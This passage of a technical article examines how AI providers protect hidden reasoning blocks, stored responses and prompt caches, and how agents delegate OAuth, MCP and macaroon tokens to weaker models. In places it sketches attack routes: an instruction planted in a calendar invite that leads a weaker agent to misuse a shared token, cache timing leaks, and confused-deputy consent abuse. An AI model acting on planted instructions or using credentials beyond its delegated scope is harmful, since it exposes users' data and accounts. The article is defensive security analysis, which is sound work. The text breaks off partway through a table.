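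Changing keys regularly also reduces the risk of a nonce repeating under the same key. A repeat can reveal relationships between two encrypted texts and, in some common schemes, help someone forge a tag. With random 96-bit nonces, the chance of a repeat among n blocks is roughly n²/2⁹⁷, or about 1 in 158,000 for a trillion blocks under one key. Panfilov and colleagues consider nonces critical because customers apparently share a key. They recommend that the service choose each nonce unpredictably and confirm that it is unique before issuing the block.

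Removing the blocks before publication works regardless of what the provider does. Panfilov and colleagues also advise organizations to keep raw transcripts out of shared repositories, even after someone has cleaned the readable text. A script that strips reasoning has to check for more than one block type. Claude's API returns some reasoning as "redacted" blocks, and Anthropic warns that code filtering only for ordinary reasoning blocks will miss them.

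Anthropic gives a more precise rule for conversations that developers want to continue. When they remove a password, personal data or planted text from the history, they should also remove every reasoning block after the first place it appears, because Claude may have repeated it in any of those blocks and developers can't read them to check. Earlier blocks can stay.

### Anthropic's prefix and account checks

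Anthropic began enforcing a conversation check on September 1, 2026, with the release of Fable 5.1, under an arrangement it calls *preserved thinking*. A reasoning block remains valid only if everything before it is the same as when Claude wrote the block. Anthropic calls this earlier material the *prefix* and the comparison the *prefix check*. The prefix includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message.

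The prefix check identifies a conversation by its contents, so it doesn't need a trustworthy session identifier. If a developer splits a conversation into two branches, both share the same opening, so the reasoning from before the split should remain valid in each. The check also comes close to P2. According to Anthropic, developers may omit earlier turns' reasoning when no tool call is in progress, but they may not omit a block between two they keep.

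Anthropic added the account check on September 28, with Sonnet 5.5. Besides protecting leaked transcripts, according to Anthropic, it makes it harder for people who copy models to carry on with their collected transcripts in new accounts after a ban. The two checks cover different models:

| Model | Accounts for which Anthropic enforces the prefix check by default | Do its blocks work only in their own or a linked account? |
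|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after August 31, 2026 | No |
| Opus 5 and earlier models | None | No |

(Anthropic's developer pages also include Mythos 5.1 among the models with a prefix check, but the help page that sets out the account dates omits it.)

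Anthropic says it started with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse comes from them. The cut-off also avoided disrupting existing customers whose software might have depended on editing old messages. For an older account that uses Fable 5.1, the service still makes the comparison and can report a mismatch, but passes the reasoning to the model anyway. Developers can use these reports to find where their software edits history, and can opt in to enforcement. On November 9, Anthropic began enforcing the prefix check for every account on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

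The account check covers fewer models. A block from Opus 5.5 can still work in an unrelated account if the history around it is intact, so people who publish Opus 5.5 sessions can't rely on this check and should remove the blocks themselves. As a partial safeguard, on requests to most of its recent models, Anthropic can leave out a block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. This resembles the revocation Panfilov and colleagues recommended, applied to everything an account has produced. It also suggests that Anthropic's service can identify which account a block came from even where it doesn't enforce the account check.

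Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, so what counts as an account varies by platform. It is the customer's organization on Anthropic's own API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a Google Cloud project on Google's service. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organization on its own platform, the same AWS organization or the same Google Cloud organization.

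Customers move conversations between these platforms. In January 2026, before the new checks were introduced, requests began to fail with an error about invalid signatures in reasoning blocks. Anthropic's notice *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Google until the problem was fixed. Even after the fix, some responses generated on one platform during an eight-hour period could still cause errors on another. Blocks from older models can still be moved across platforms, but blocks covered by the account check can be moved only between linked accounts.

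### One conversation in four requests

Suppose a developer uses Fable 5.2 to find out why a program calculates some invoices incorrectly. The developer's first message leads to reasoning block 1 and an answer. A second message leads to reasoning block 2 and another answer. A third request then includes this history and a new question. The outcome depends on what has changed:

| Third request | Block 1 | Block 2 | Result |
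|---|---|---|---|
| Same account, unchanged history | Used | Used | The model continues with all its earlier reasoning |
| Same account, but the second message has new wording | Valid | Fails the prefix check | An error, or an answer without block 2 if the developer has chosen that setting |
| Unlinked account, unchanged history | Dropped | Dropped | An answer based only on the visible conversation, with no error |
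| Linked account, unchanged history | Used | Used | The model continues with all its earlier reasoning |

Block 1 is still valid in the edited history because nothing before it has changed. If the developer had edited the system prompt or the tools, both blocks would have failed. Resending the same request doesn't help, since the history still doesn't match. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error usually identifies what changed, such as the tools list or the first message that differs.

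The unlinked account gets an answer because Anthropic treats a change of account as a legitimate event, like a change of model. Panfilov and colleagues would have the service reject the block, which could mean dropping it or refusing the whole request. Dropping the block lets the conversation continue, but a developer who hasn't asked for a report may not notice the loss. An edited history produces an error by default, so the developer has to notice it and decide what to do.

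The account check protects only the hidden reasoning. The visible messages in the third request came from the stranger's own copy of the transcript, so any password in them was already exposed. The check also relies on trust between the users of linked accounts. If two departments' accounts belong to the same parent organization, an employee in one department can continue a session from the other, along with any private information in its reasoning.

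### What editing a conversation costs

Before September, developers could rewrite earlier turns without losing any reasoning, and many did. Anthropic says the most common reason integrations need to change is probably that the developer's own software shortens conversations. Other causes include reminders that the software inserts for one turn and then deletes, and system prompts that it rebuilds for every request. The system prompt comes before every block, so even a small change to it, such as an updated time of day, would invalidate them all.

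Whether compaction fails the check depends on how the software does it. OpenRouter tells its customers that replacing the entire history with one summary never fails, because no old reasoning blocks remain. Keeping the last few turns word for word after the summary can fail, because Claude wrote the reasoning in those turns after the full history, not after a summary. Preparing the summary in the background can fail in the same way. These methods are popular because recent turns often contain details that a summary would lose.

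Anthropic has since added alternatives to most of these edits. Since September 14, its service has been able to produce a signed summary that the client sends in place of the old messages, and the reasoning in recent turns can stay valid. This gives developers much of what the Merkle tree was meant to provide. Developers can also add or remove tools mid-conversation without changing the original list, and can insert a reminder that stays in the history but reaches the model for only one turn. Some of these features are still in beta or don't work on every cloud platform, so developers who use several platforms may have to maintain more than one method.

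Developers who can't adapt their software yet can have the service drop the blocks that fail. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure and warns that it can greatly increase output tokens, because Claude may have to redo its reasoning. Software that edits the history once loses reasoning only once, because later reasoning binds to the edited version, but software that edits an early message on every turn loses the accumulated reasoning each time.

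A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives some idea of what happens when a model repeatedly loses its earlier reasoning. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle, but it kept clearing it on every turn. Anthropic later explained that Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it had made its choices. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool use. This was a severe case, and losing a single block probably does much less harm.

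Even before the prefix check, changing an early message meant losing the cached results for everything after it. On Fable 5.1, reading input from the cache costs $0.25 per million tokens, compared with $10 for new input, so a 200,000-token conversation costs about 5 cents to read from the cache and $2 to process again. Developers with long conversations therefore already had a strong reason to leave the history alone. With the prefix check, editing the history also means losing reasoning.

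Enforcement can be less predictable when requests go through an intermediary. OpenRouter reports in its guide to Fable 5.1 that enforcement depends on which provider serves the request. Some providers already return the error, and others might start at any time. OpenRouter passes the error on and doesn't drop blocks for the developer. The safest approach is to add new messages only at the end of a conversation and never change old ones.

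### OpenAI's organization check and the LiteLLM incident

OpenAI was checking accounts on at least some requests months before Green's experiments. According to the error message behind the LiteLLM failure in February 2026, the organization recorded for the encrypted content did not match the one receiving it. LiteLLM treated all of a customer's accounts as interchangeable, so in follow-up requests it often sent reasoning to an account that hadn't produced it.

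The failures became more common as customers added accounts. If LiteLLM chose among N accounts at random, a follow-up would reach the wrong one with probability (N − 1)/N, which is half the time with two accounts and three quarters of the time with four. LiteLLM could already keep all of a user's requests on one account, but that limited the user to a fraction of the total capacity. Another existing option relied on the previous response's identifier, which some programs, including OpenAI's Codex, didn't send.

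Kankute and colleagues fixed this by having LiteLLM label each encrypted item with the account configuration that produced it. When the item comes back, LiteLLM reads the label, removes it and sends the request to the matching account. Requests without encrypted items can still go to any account. A follow-up request with an encrypted item skips LiteLLM's own limits on how busy an account may be, because the request would fail on any other account. The fix initially missed streamed responses, and Codex users kept seeing the error until a second correction on March 3.

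The February error is hard to reconcile with two later findings. In May, Green found that OpenAI's service accepted reasoning from a different account, and in July, Panfilov and colleagues recovered reasoning from other people's published GPT sessions. Kankute and colleagues attribute the error to OpenAI encrypting the content with a key belonging to the organization, whereas Green inferred a single global key. The error is consistent with either explanation, because a service with a global key could also record the organization in each block and check it.

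OpenAI may have enforced the check only for certain models or platforms, or relaxed it between February and May. The example in the incident report uses accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which might have had different rules from OpenAI's own service. Green's accounts might also have belonged to the same organization, though that wouldn't explain the published sessions in July. None of the three publications establishes which explanation is correct. The February error shows that OpenAI had a working organization check in at least one setting, but the later results show that it did not apply everywhere.

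The evidence about the current rules at OpenAI and Google is less direct than Anthropic's documentation. Panfilov and colleagues summarize the fixes that stopped their extraction method but don't specify which company added which check. For Google in particular, it is unclear whether a Gemini block now works only in its original account, only in its original conversation, or under some other condition that happened to stop the method.

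## State kept on the server and shared caches

A provider can store hidden reasoning on its own servers instead of sending it to the client. It returns an identifier, which the client sends with its next message. The client then can't alter the reasoning or publish it by accident, and the provider can delete it. But the provider still has to check who is using the identifier and which model will read the stored reasoning. It also has to keep customers' data, which some customers don't allow.

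### Looking up a stored response

OpenAI's stored responses work this way. Developers can also attach responses to a conversation object, whose identifier works across sessions and devices, according to OpenAI. A safe lookup could work like this (the steps are a general design, not OpenAI's published procedure):

1. The client sends a new message, the identifier of the previous response and its login credential.
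2. The service uses the credential to establish which account is making the request.
3. It finds the record with that identifier. The record contains the earlier messages and reasoning, the owner's account, and the model that wrote each piece of reasoning.
4. It compares the owner with the requesting account and refuses the request if they don't match.
5. It leaves out any reasoning that the requested model may not read.
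6. It puts the rest into the model's input, followed by the new message.
7. It stores the new response under a new identifier, linked to the old one.

If the service skips step 4 and relies on identifiers being hard to guess, each identifier is a bearer token, just as an unbound reasoning block is. Anyone who has it can continue the conversation. Guessing one is impractical, since with random 128-bit identifiers and a billion stored responses, each guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10²⁹ chance of matching. But if a developer pastes an identifier into a bug report, anyone who can read the report can copy it.

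With step 4, the identifier only specifies which record the client wants, and the permission comes from the login. Making the identifier hard to guess is still worthwhile, in case an engineer forgets the ownership check somewhere. A well-designed service also returns the same error for another customer's record as for one that doesn't exist, so that strangers can't find out which identifiers are real.

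A service can also limit an identifier to one network connection. OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes a service that holds the most recent response in memory belonging to the client's open connection. If the developer has turned storage off, the service writes nothing to disk and returns a "not found" error for an identifier that is no longer in memory. A copied identifier should therefore be useless on any other connection, but a client whose connection drops has to send the whole context again.

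### Applications with many users

The ownership check identifies an account, but an application may serve thousands of users through one account. Suppose a company's support chatbot accepts a response identifier from a user's browser and forwards it to OpenAI with the company's credential. If one user sends an identifier from another user's conversation, the check passes because the company's account owns both users' records. Like Hardy's compiler, the chatbot takes a name from its user and uses its own permission to open the record.

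The application therefore needs its own record of which user owns each conversation, and has to check it before forwarding an identifier. As a partial backstop, OpenAI lets developers label each request with a *safety identifier* for the end user. According to OpenAI, from GPT-6.2 on, the API removes reasoning if the request that created it and the request that reuses it have different labels. The check passes if both requests omit the label, so it doesn't protect an application that never sends one. The documented check also removes only reasoning, so the application still has to protect the other user's visible messages.

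### Stored records and encrypted blocks compared

| | Encrypted block held by the client | Record held by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The provider has to recognize the block and refuse it, because copies may exist anywhere | Deleting the record makes every copy of its identifier useless |
| Storage cost | The customer stores the history and sends it with every request | The provider stores the history where whichever server handles the next request can reach it |
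| Data retention | The provider need not keep the content between requests | The provider keeps the content until it expires or someone deletes it |
| Change of model | The service has to check which model wrote the block | The service has to check which model wrote the stored reasoning |
| Leaked transcript | Contains the reasoning in encrypted form | Contains at most an identifier, besides the visible conversation |

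Keeping the reasoning on the server would have made the published agent sessions much less revealing. The files that Panfilov and colleagues collected would have contained identifiers instead of encrypted reasoning, although any passwords in the visible text would have remained. But a break-in at the provider could expose every stored conversation. If clients hold the encrypted blocks instead, a thief who steals the provider's key must also obtain the blocks.

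Deleting stored state is a clean way to revoke it, but developers also need to know what expires without deletion. OpenAI says the usual 30-day limit on stored responses does not apply to those attached to a conversation object. Microsoft documents no setting for changing the retention period on Azure, its cloud, but says customers can delete a stored response early.

Customers also lose some freedom to move their conversations. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the API does not return the encrypted reasoning of a stored response. The user wanted to switch projects partway through a conversation and to resume conversations after 30 days. The complaint is reasonable, but the restriction has a security benefit, because deleting the stored record would not revoke copies that customers had exported.

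Using an identifier doesn't reduce the cost of a long conversation, either. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input at every turn, so the client only avoids resending it.

A provider that stores the reasoning on its servers still needs a rule about which models may read it, so step 5 is as necessary as step 4. If a customer could continue a stronger model's stored conversation on a weaker one, the weaker model would receive the hidden reasoning without any block leaving the provider's servers.

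According to OpenAI's documentation, the API removes earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family, to a less capable model in the same family, to another organization, or to a different workspace under a different user. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes reasoning if the developer has edited anything before it. Deleting whole items doesn't by itself count as an edit, so this check is looser than Anthropic's in one respect.

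These rules are stricter than letting every model in a family read the others' reasoning, but another passage in OpenAI's guide still describes reuse in both directions within a family. The removal rule probably reflects current practice better, since OpenAI presents it as a safeguard against distillation. If so, OpenAI has a one-way rule within each family, much like Anthropic's.

### Retention and safety monitoring

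OpenAI keeps some data even when response storage is turned off. By default, it writes abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, and generally keeps them for up to 30 days. Customers need approval to exclude their content from these logs. Zero data retention excludes it, but OpenAI says conversation objects aren't eligible. When a response runs in the background, OpenAI also writes it to disk for roughly ten minutes so that the client can collect it.

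A service that stores nothing between requests is also harder to monitor for misuse. OpenAI argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, whereas its earlier safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction separately. Panfilov and colleagues suggested monitoring for the same block in many sessions, which is difficult for the same reason, since it requires keeping at least a record of the blocks' fingerprints, though not their contents.

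OpenAI previewed its answer, *Private Safety Processing*, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. In the preview, the data could stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI could store it under encryption keys the customer controls. The second option is the reverse of a reasoning block, which the customer stores and only the provider can decrypt.

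OpenAI's current documentation requires customer-controlled storage for the zero-retention version. In a separate version, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI also reserves the right, with advance written notice, to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. A customer who chose the stateless design to avoid all retention may therefore have to accept some retention to use a new model.

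### What a cache entry contains

Providers also keep prompt caches, so that a model doesn't have to process the same opening twice. A cache entry contains sets of numbers, called *keys* and *values*, which the model calculates for each token and uses to refer back to that token later. OpenAI points out that this *key-value cache* doesn't contain the text itself. The model still generates a fresh answer.

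These numbers take up far more space than the text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token needs:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

The initial 2 counts the key and the value. A 10,000-token prompt therefore needs about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with roughly 40 kilobytes for its text. This helps explain why providers keep text for weeks but cache entries for minutes or hours. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds entries in memory for five minutes or an hour, renews that period whenever a request uses them, and deletes them promptly after they expire. OpenAI has no command for clearing its cache, so a customer who wants an entry removed has to wait for it to expire.

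A cache entry normally belongs to one model because its keys and values depend on that model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Another model may have a different number of layers, and even in a model of the same shape, different weights would give the keys and values a different meaning. In Claude Code, most models also have a separate cache for each effort level, which controls how much the model thinks, according to Anthropic.

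### What a shared cache reveals

A client can use a cache entry only by sending the same opening text, so a match doesn't give anyone text they didn't already have. But the faster response can reveal that someone else sent that text recently. This matters most when the text is predictable except for one private detail, such as a person's name in a standard form.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how widely 17 providers shared their caches. In September and early October 2024, they compared response times for prompts likely to be in the cache with times for new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests. They looked for sharing within one user's requests, then between users in the same organization, then between unrelated customers.

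They found caching at eight providers, and all but Anthropic shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. For OpenAI, that was an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. The chat models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organization, as both companies had documented.

The audit could miss a cache. DeepSeek documented one, but the audit detected no difference in its response times. The token counts in DeepSeek's responses confirmed that it cached prompts and kept users' caches separate. The audit also covered only one or two models at each provider, so its results don't describe everything those companies offered.

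Gu and colleagues could not use the leak to reconstruct unknown prompts in practice, because one wrong token breaks the match and testing a guess puts that guess into the cache, which spoils later measurements. They didn't rule out better attacks, particularly on prompts with a known template.

The timings also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model used a *decoder-only* design, in which the model processes each token without using later ones. OpenAI had not disclosed this. Separating customers' caches wouldn't hide such information, because a customer could learn it by timing their own requests.

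The researchers informed the affected providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared. OpenAI now states in its documentation that it doesn't share caches across organizations or processing regions.

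### How providers keep caches apart

A provider could hide cache hits by delaying them until they looked like misses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites a finding that caching can cut the wait for the first token by up to 73%, and says such delays would remove most of this gain for customers, though the provider would still save computing power. Delays also wouldn't hide the cached-token counts that some APIs include in their responses for billing. A separate cache for each user removes the cause of the leak and still allows reuse within a conversation.

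Isolation by organization is weaker, because employees may be able to learn about each other's prompts. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive with sensitive business information. Anthropic's own API appears to use a narrower boundary. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a set of third-party course notes, lists isolation by workspace (a division of an organization) for that API and by organization for Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud. Isolation by workspace would match the limits on Anthropic's fallback credit.

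An application that serves many customers through one account can divide its cache by giving each customer a separate cache key. OpenAI says these keys help prevent one user from probing for another's prompts. That is a weaker assurance than its rule against sharing caches between organizations.

Isolating customers' caches costs money when their requests share a long opening, such as an application's standing instructions. On most recent OpenAI models, writing an opening to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it costs 0.1 times. Suppose 100 customers each make ten requests before the entries expire. If they share a cache, the opening costs 1.25 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101 times its normal price. With separate caches, it costs 100 × (1.25 + 9 × 0.1), or 215 times. Without caching, it would cost 1,000 times. Isolation therefore roughly doubles the cost of the opening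 but preserves most of the saving. If each customer made only one request, separate caches would save nothing.

Companies that run their own models can choose the boundary themselves. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, divides each prompt into blocks of tokens and caches only full blocks. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes, it identifies each block with a hash:

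hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, tokensₙ, extraₙ)

Here hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous block, tokensₙ is the text of the current one, and extraₙ contains anything else that should separate otherwise identical blocks. The operator can put a *cache salt*, a value chosen for each customer or trusted group, into the first block's extra data. If two customers send the same prompt with different salts, every hash in the chain differs, so neither can reuse the other's entries.

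Developers added salts in response to a known leak. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), a security advisory from May, reports that vLLM's caching could expose information through timing, and links to the code change that introduced the salts. vLLM describes salting as protection without a loss of performance. That is true within a group that shares a salt, but a prompt opening common to several groups has to be processed separately for each one.

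Salting is optional, and the salt comes with the request. If outside users could choose their own salt, anyone who learned a group's salt could share that group's cache, which would make the salt another bearer token. The operator should therefore set the salt on the server, based on the user's login.

The choice of hash function also matters because if two different prompts produced the same hash, one customer's request could use state computed from another's text, which would be worse than a timing leak. vLLM has used the cryptographic function SHA-256 by default since version 0.11. It also offers faster functions that are not cryptographically secure, and warns that collisions could leak private information on shared systems.

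### Reusing cached state between models

Operators might want to share a cache between similar models, such as variants of a base model that use different *adapters*, small sets of additional weights that specialize it for different tasks. vLLM includes the adapter's identifier in the extra data, so these variants don't reuse each other's entries. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are even more similar, since Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. Their cached numbers would presumably be interchangeable, but Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each.

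A provider that shared cache entries between models would also have to apply its reading rules to the cache. Earlier reasoning is part of the model's input, so the cache may contain keys and values computed from it. A weaker model that could use those entries would have access to the stronger model's reasoning, even if the service had refused to decrypt the reasoning block for the weaker model.

Exact matching prevents this if the service removes forbidden reasoning before checking the cache. Removing a piece of reasoning changes the hash of that block and every later one, so the match ends there. The service then has to process the rest of the conversation again.

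Looser forms of reuse would be riskier. Gu and colleagues mention, but didn't test, research systems that reuse keys and values even when the openings don't match exactly. Such a system might discard the entries for the hidden reasoning and keep those for the visible answer after it. But the model had access to the reasoning when it computed the answer's entries, so they may still carry information from it. Before sharing them with a model at another safeguard tier, a provider would need to record which model and customer each entry came from and what hidden reasoning preceded it.

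## Access tokens when one model delegates to another

Access tokens often work on other companies' services, whereas reasoning blocks, stored responses and cache entries work only on the provider's own servers. A mistake with a token can therefore affect a user's mail, calendar or bank account. The risk grows when a strong model plans a task and hands parts of it to weaker, cheaper models, because each of them may need some of the user's permissions.

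Many of these tokens come from OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people let an app use their data. The user approves the access, an *authorization server* issues the token, and a *client* (the app) presents it to a *resource server*, such as a calendar service. A token's *scopes* list the kinds of access it allows, such as reading a calendar.

With AI, the client is usually an *agent*, a program that sends text to a model and calls tools according to the model's output. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, so that planted instructions can't make the model disclose them. So when one model delegates to another, the agent running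 the strong model (the *orchestrator*), not the model itself, should give a token to the agent running the weaker model.

### Passing on the whole token

Suppose a user lets an assistant read and change their mail and calendar, and asks it to arrange a meeting. The orchestrator asks a weaker agent to find a free hour, which requires reading the calendar for a minute or so. If the orchestrator hands over its own token, the weaker agent can also send mail and delete appointments until the token expires. A misleading instruction hidden in a calendar invitation might lead it to do so.

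The calendar service can't prevent this, because the token is genuine and permits all of those operations. Its logs can show the user and the assistant's registered name, but not which agent sent the request or which model chose the action. If an appointment disappears, the reason can be found only in the assistant's own records. Revoking the token would also stop every other agent that shares it.

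*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, argues that replaying a user's token is impersonation and destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable. It attributes the problem to OAuth's assumptions that a person is present to consent and that there is only one step between the client and the service.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) gives a more mundane reason. Companies create agents for individual channels, repositories or projects, but the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue credentials for it, so in practice all the agents end up sharing one credential.

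### Restricting a token to one service

The simplest remedy is to limit where a token works. The IETF's *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707) lets a client specify which service it wants to use when it requests a token. The authorization server should record that service as the token's *audience*, and other services should refuse the token. The authorization server returns an error if it doesn't recognize the service or won't allow it.

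The assistant could therefore hold one token for mail and another for the calendar, and give the weaker agent only the calendar token. That agent couldn't read mail, but it could still delete appointments, because a token's audience limits which services accept it, not what the agent can do there.

The standard says only that the authorization server "should" restrict a token's audience, so a client can't count on it. The restriction also has no effect unless the receiving service checks it.

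### Identifying the user and the agent separately

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define a way to trade one token for another. In the meeting example, an exchange could go like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the authorization server the user's token as the *subject token*, and a token identifying the weaker agent as the *actor token*.
2. It asks for a token that works only at the calendar service and only for reading.
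3. The authorization server checks both tokens and whether its policy lets this agent act for this user.
4. It issues a new token with the user as the subject and the weaker agent as the actor.
5. The calendar service uses both identities to decide the request, and records both in its log.

The user's original token can include a "may act" field that specifies who is allowed to become the actor. If the field names only the scheduling agent, the authorization server can refuse an exchange for any other agent.

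The protocol also allows impersonation. If the authorization server issues a token with no actor, the calendar service can't distinguish the agent from the user. Token exchange therefore helps with attribution only if the server records the actor in the token.

If the weaker agent delegates again, the new token can list earlier actors inside the current actor's entry, but under the standard this list is only informational. A service bases its access decision on the subject and the current actor. According to a draft on delegation chains submitted to the IETF, token exchange also doesn't define how to preserve and check the path across several exchanges. The draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a service can read and whether the service can verify it.

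The token exchange standard lets an authorization server record the earlier actors in a delegation chain. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but this is true only if the server omits those actors.

### Requiring proof of a key

Even a narrow token that names the right actor may be a bearer token, which anyone who copies it from a log can use. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by tying the token to a key pair. The agent creates the pair and keeps the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key. With each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's address and method, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks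 the signature against the public key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

Binding an access token to a private key protects against theft more than against careless delegation, because an orchestrator that hands over both the key and the token gives away all the access the token allows. If each agent has its own key, the orchestrator's token won't work for the weaker agent, so the orchestrator has to obtain a separate token for that agent. The signed statement that proves possession of the key doesn't cover the body of the request, so the service can't use it to tell whether somebody changed the details of an appointment in transit.

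The orchestrator can also avoid handing over any token. *AI Identity* describes *vaults*, which hold the credentials and give agents only handles that refer to them. An agent that leaks its handle hasn't leaked the credential, and canceling the handle revokes access. The vault still has to check who is using the handle, as with the identifier of a stored response, and also what they want to do with it.

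### The Model Context Protocol's token rules

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as calendar search, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the number at the start of the year.

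Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current July 28 specification, requires a client to include the MCP server's address as a parameter whenever it asks for a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support that parameter. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

The ban is aimed at *token passthrough*. For example, an MCP server that sits between an agent and a calendar company's API might forward whatever calendar token the agent sends, unchanged, because this saves its developer work. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several reasons against this. Clients could bypass limits and checks that depend on the token's audience. The calendar company's logs might attribute a request to the wrong source. A thief with a stolen token could use the MCP server to extract data.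 And a server that only forwards requests today may need its own security checks later, which are easier to add if its tokens were separate from the start.

An MCP server that follows the ban needs a separate token for the calendar company's API. Kasselman and colleagues, who also call forwarding an anti-pattern, suggest getting one by token exchange. According to *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a developer's blog post from May on tianpan.co, the MCP project has an open request to explicitly support exchanges on a user's behalf, and companies have been improvising in the meantime.

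MCP's account of the confused deputy describes a related mistake. The deputy is an MCP server that connects many clients to a third-party service, which identifies the server by one fixed client identifier. After a user approves the server once, the third-party service may store a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent screen next time. If new clients can register themselves with the MCP server, a malicious one may be able to exploit consent that the user gave for a different client. As in Hardy's story, the deputy uses permission it received for one party's purpose to serve another's.

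The MCP server can fix this by asking users to consent to each client separately. It must keep a list of the clients that each user has approved and check it before contacting the third-party service. Its consent page must identify the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. The July specification also deprecates the mechanism that lets clients register themselves, but keeps it for older authorization servers.

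These protections have gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules don't apply to servers that communicate directly with a client on the same machine, which get their credentials from the environment. Tying a token to its audience also depends on support from the authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The rules also do not stop two agents in one application from using the same token at the right server, since the audience is correct for both. MCP's procedure for requesting more access could make this worse. When a token lacks a permission, the client asks for a new one that combines the scopes it requested before with those it now needs. This is convenient for a single agent, but if several agents share the token, each gains every permission that any of them has needed.

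### Adding restrictions with macaroons

An orchestrator that uses token exchange has to contact the authorization server for every new token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential, called a macaroon, whose holder can narrow its authority without contacting the server. The paper's presentation slides describe macaroons as better cookies, because ordinary cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a browser, are easy to steal and carry broad authority.

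A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a tag. The tag comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short value. Nobody can feasibly produce the right value without the key, or work out the key from the value. The service starts with a secret root key *k* and an identifier *id*, and computes:

s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

It gives the holder *id* and s₀. To add a caveat c₁, the holder uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

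s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

A further caveat c₂ gives:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

The recipient gets *id*, c₁, c₂ and s₂, but neither of the earlier tags. To check the macaroon, the service starts from *k*, repeats the calculation and compares its result with s₂. If they match, it checks that every caveat is true.

A recipient can add another caveat because it needs only s₂ to compute s₃. To remove c₂, it would need s₁, the correct tag for a macaroon with only c₁. But s₁ was the key used to compute s₂, and an HMAC key can't be recovered from its output. For the same reason, the recipient can't change or reorder the existing caveats. Adding a looser caveat doesn't extend access because every caveat must be true, so "expires at six" has no effect on a macaroon that already expires at five.

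The orchestrator still has the original macaroon and must send only the narrowed copy. If the weaker agent can find the original in a shared folder or log, the caveats on its copy don't restrain it. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013), a formal study of the scheme, also describes macaroons as bearer credentials. A caveat can require the holder to prove possession of a key, but the orchestrator has to add that caveat.

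A caveat can also require confirmation from another service, such as proof that the user is still logged in. The holder obtains a second macaroon from that service and presents both. This is useful for facts that can change after the token is issued.

### A calendar token for a weaker model

Suppose one company runs both the mail and calendar services, and both use the same system to check macaroons. At 14:00, the orchestrator holds a macaroon that allows reading and writing in both services until 17:00. Before giving it to the scheduling agent, which runs a weaker model, it adds three caveats:

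s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "service = calendar")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 14:10")

The scheduling agent receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃. It then makes four requests:

| Time | Request | Does the tag match? | Are the caveats true? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:04 | Read Thursday's appointments | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| 14:05 | Add an appointment | Yes | No, because the token is read-only | Refused |
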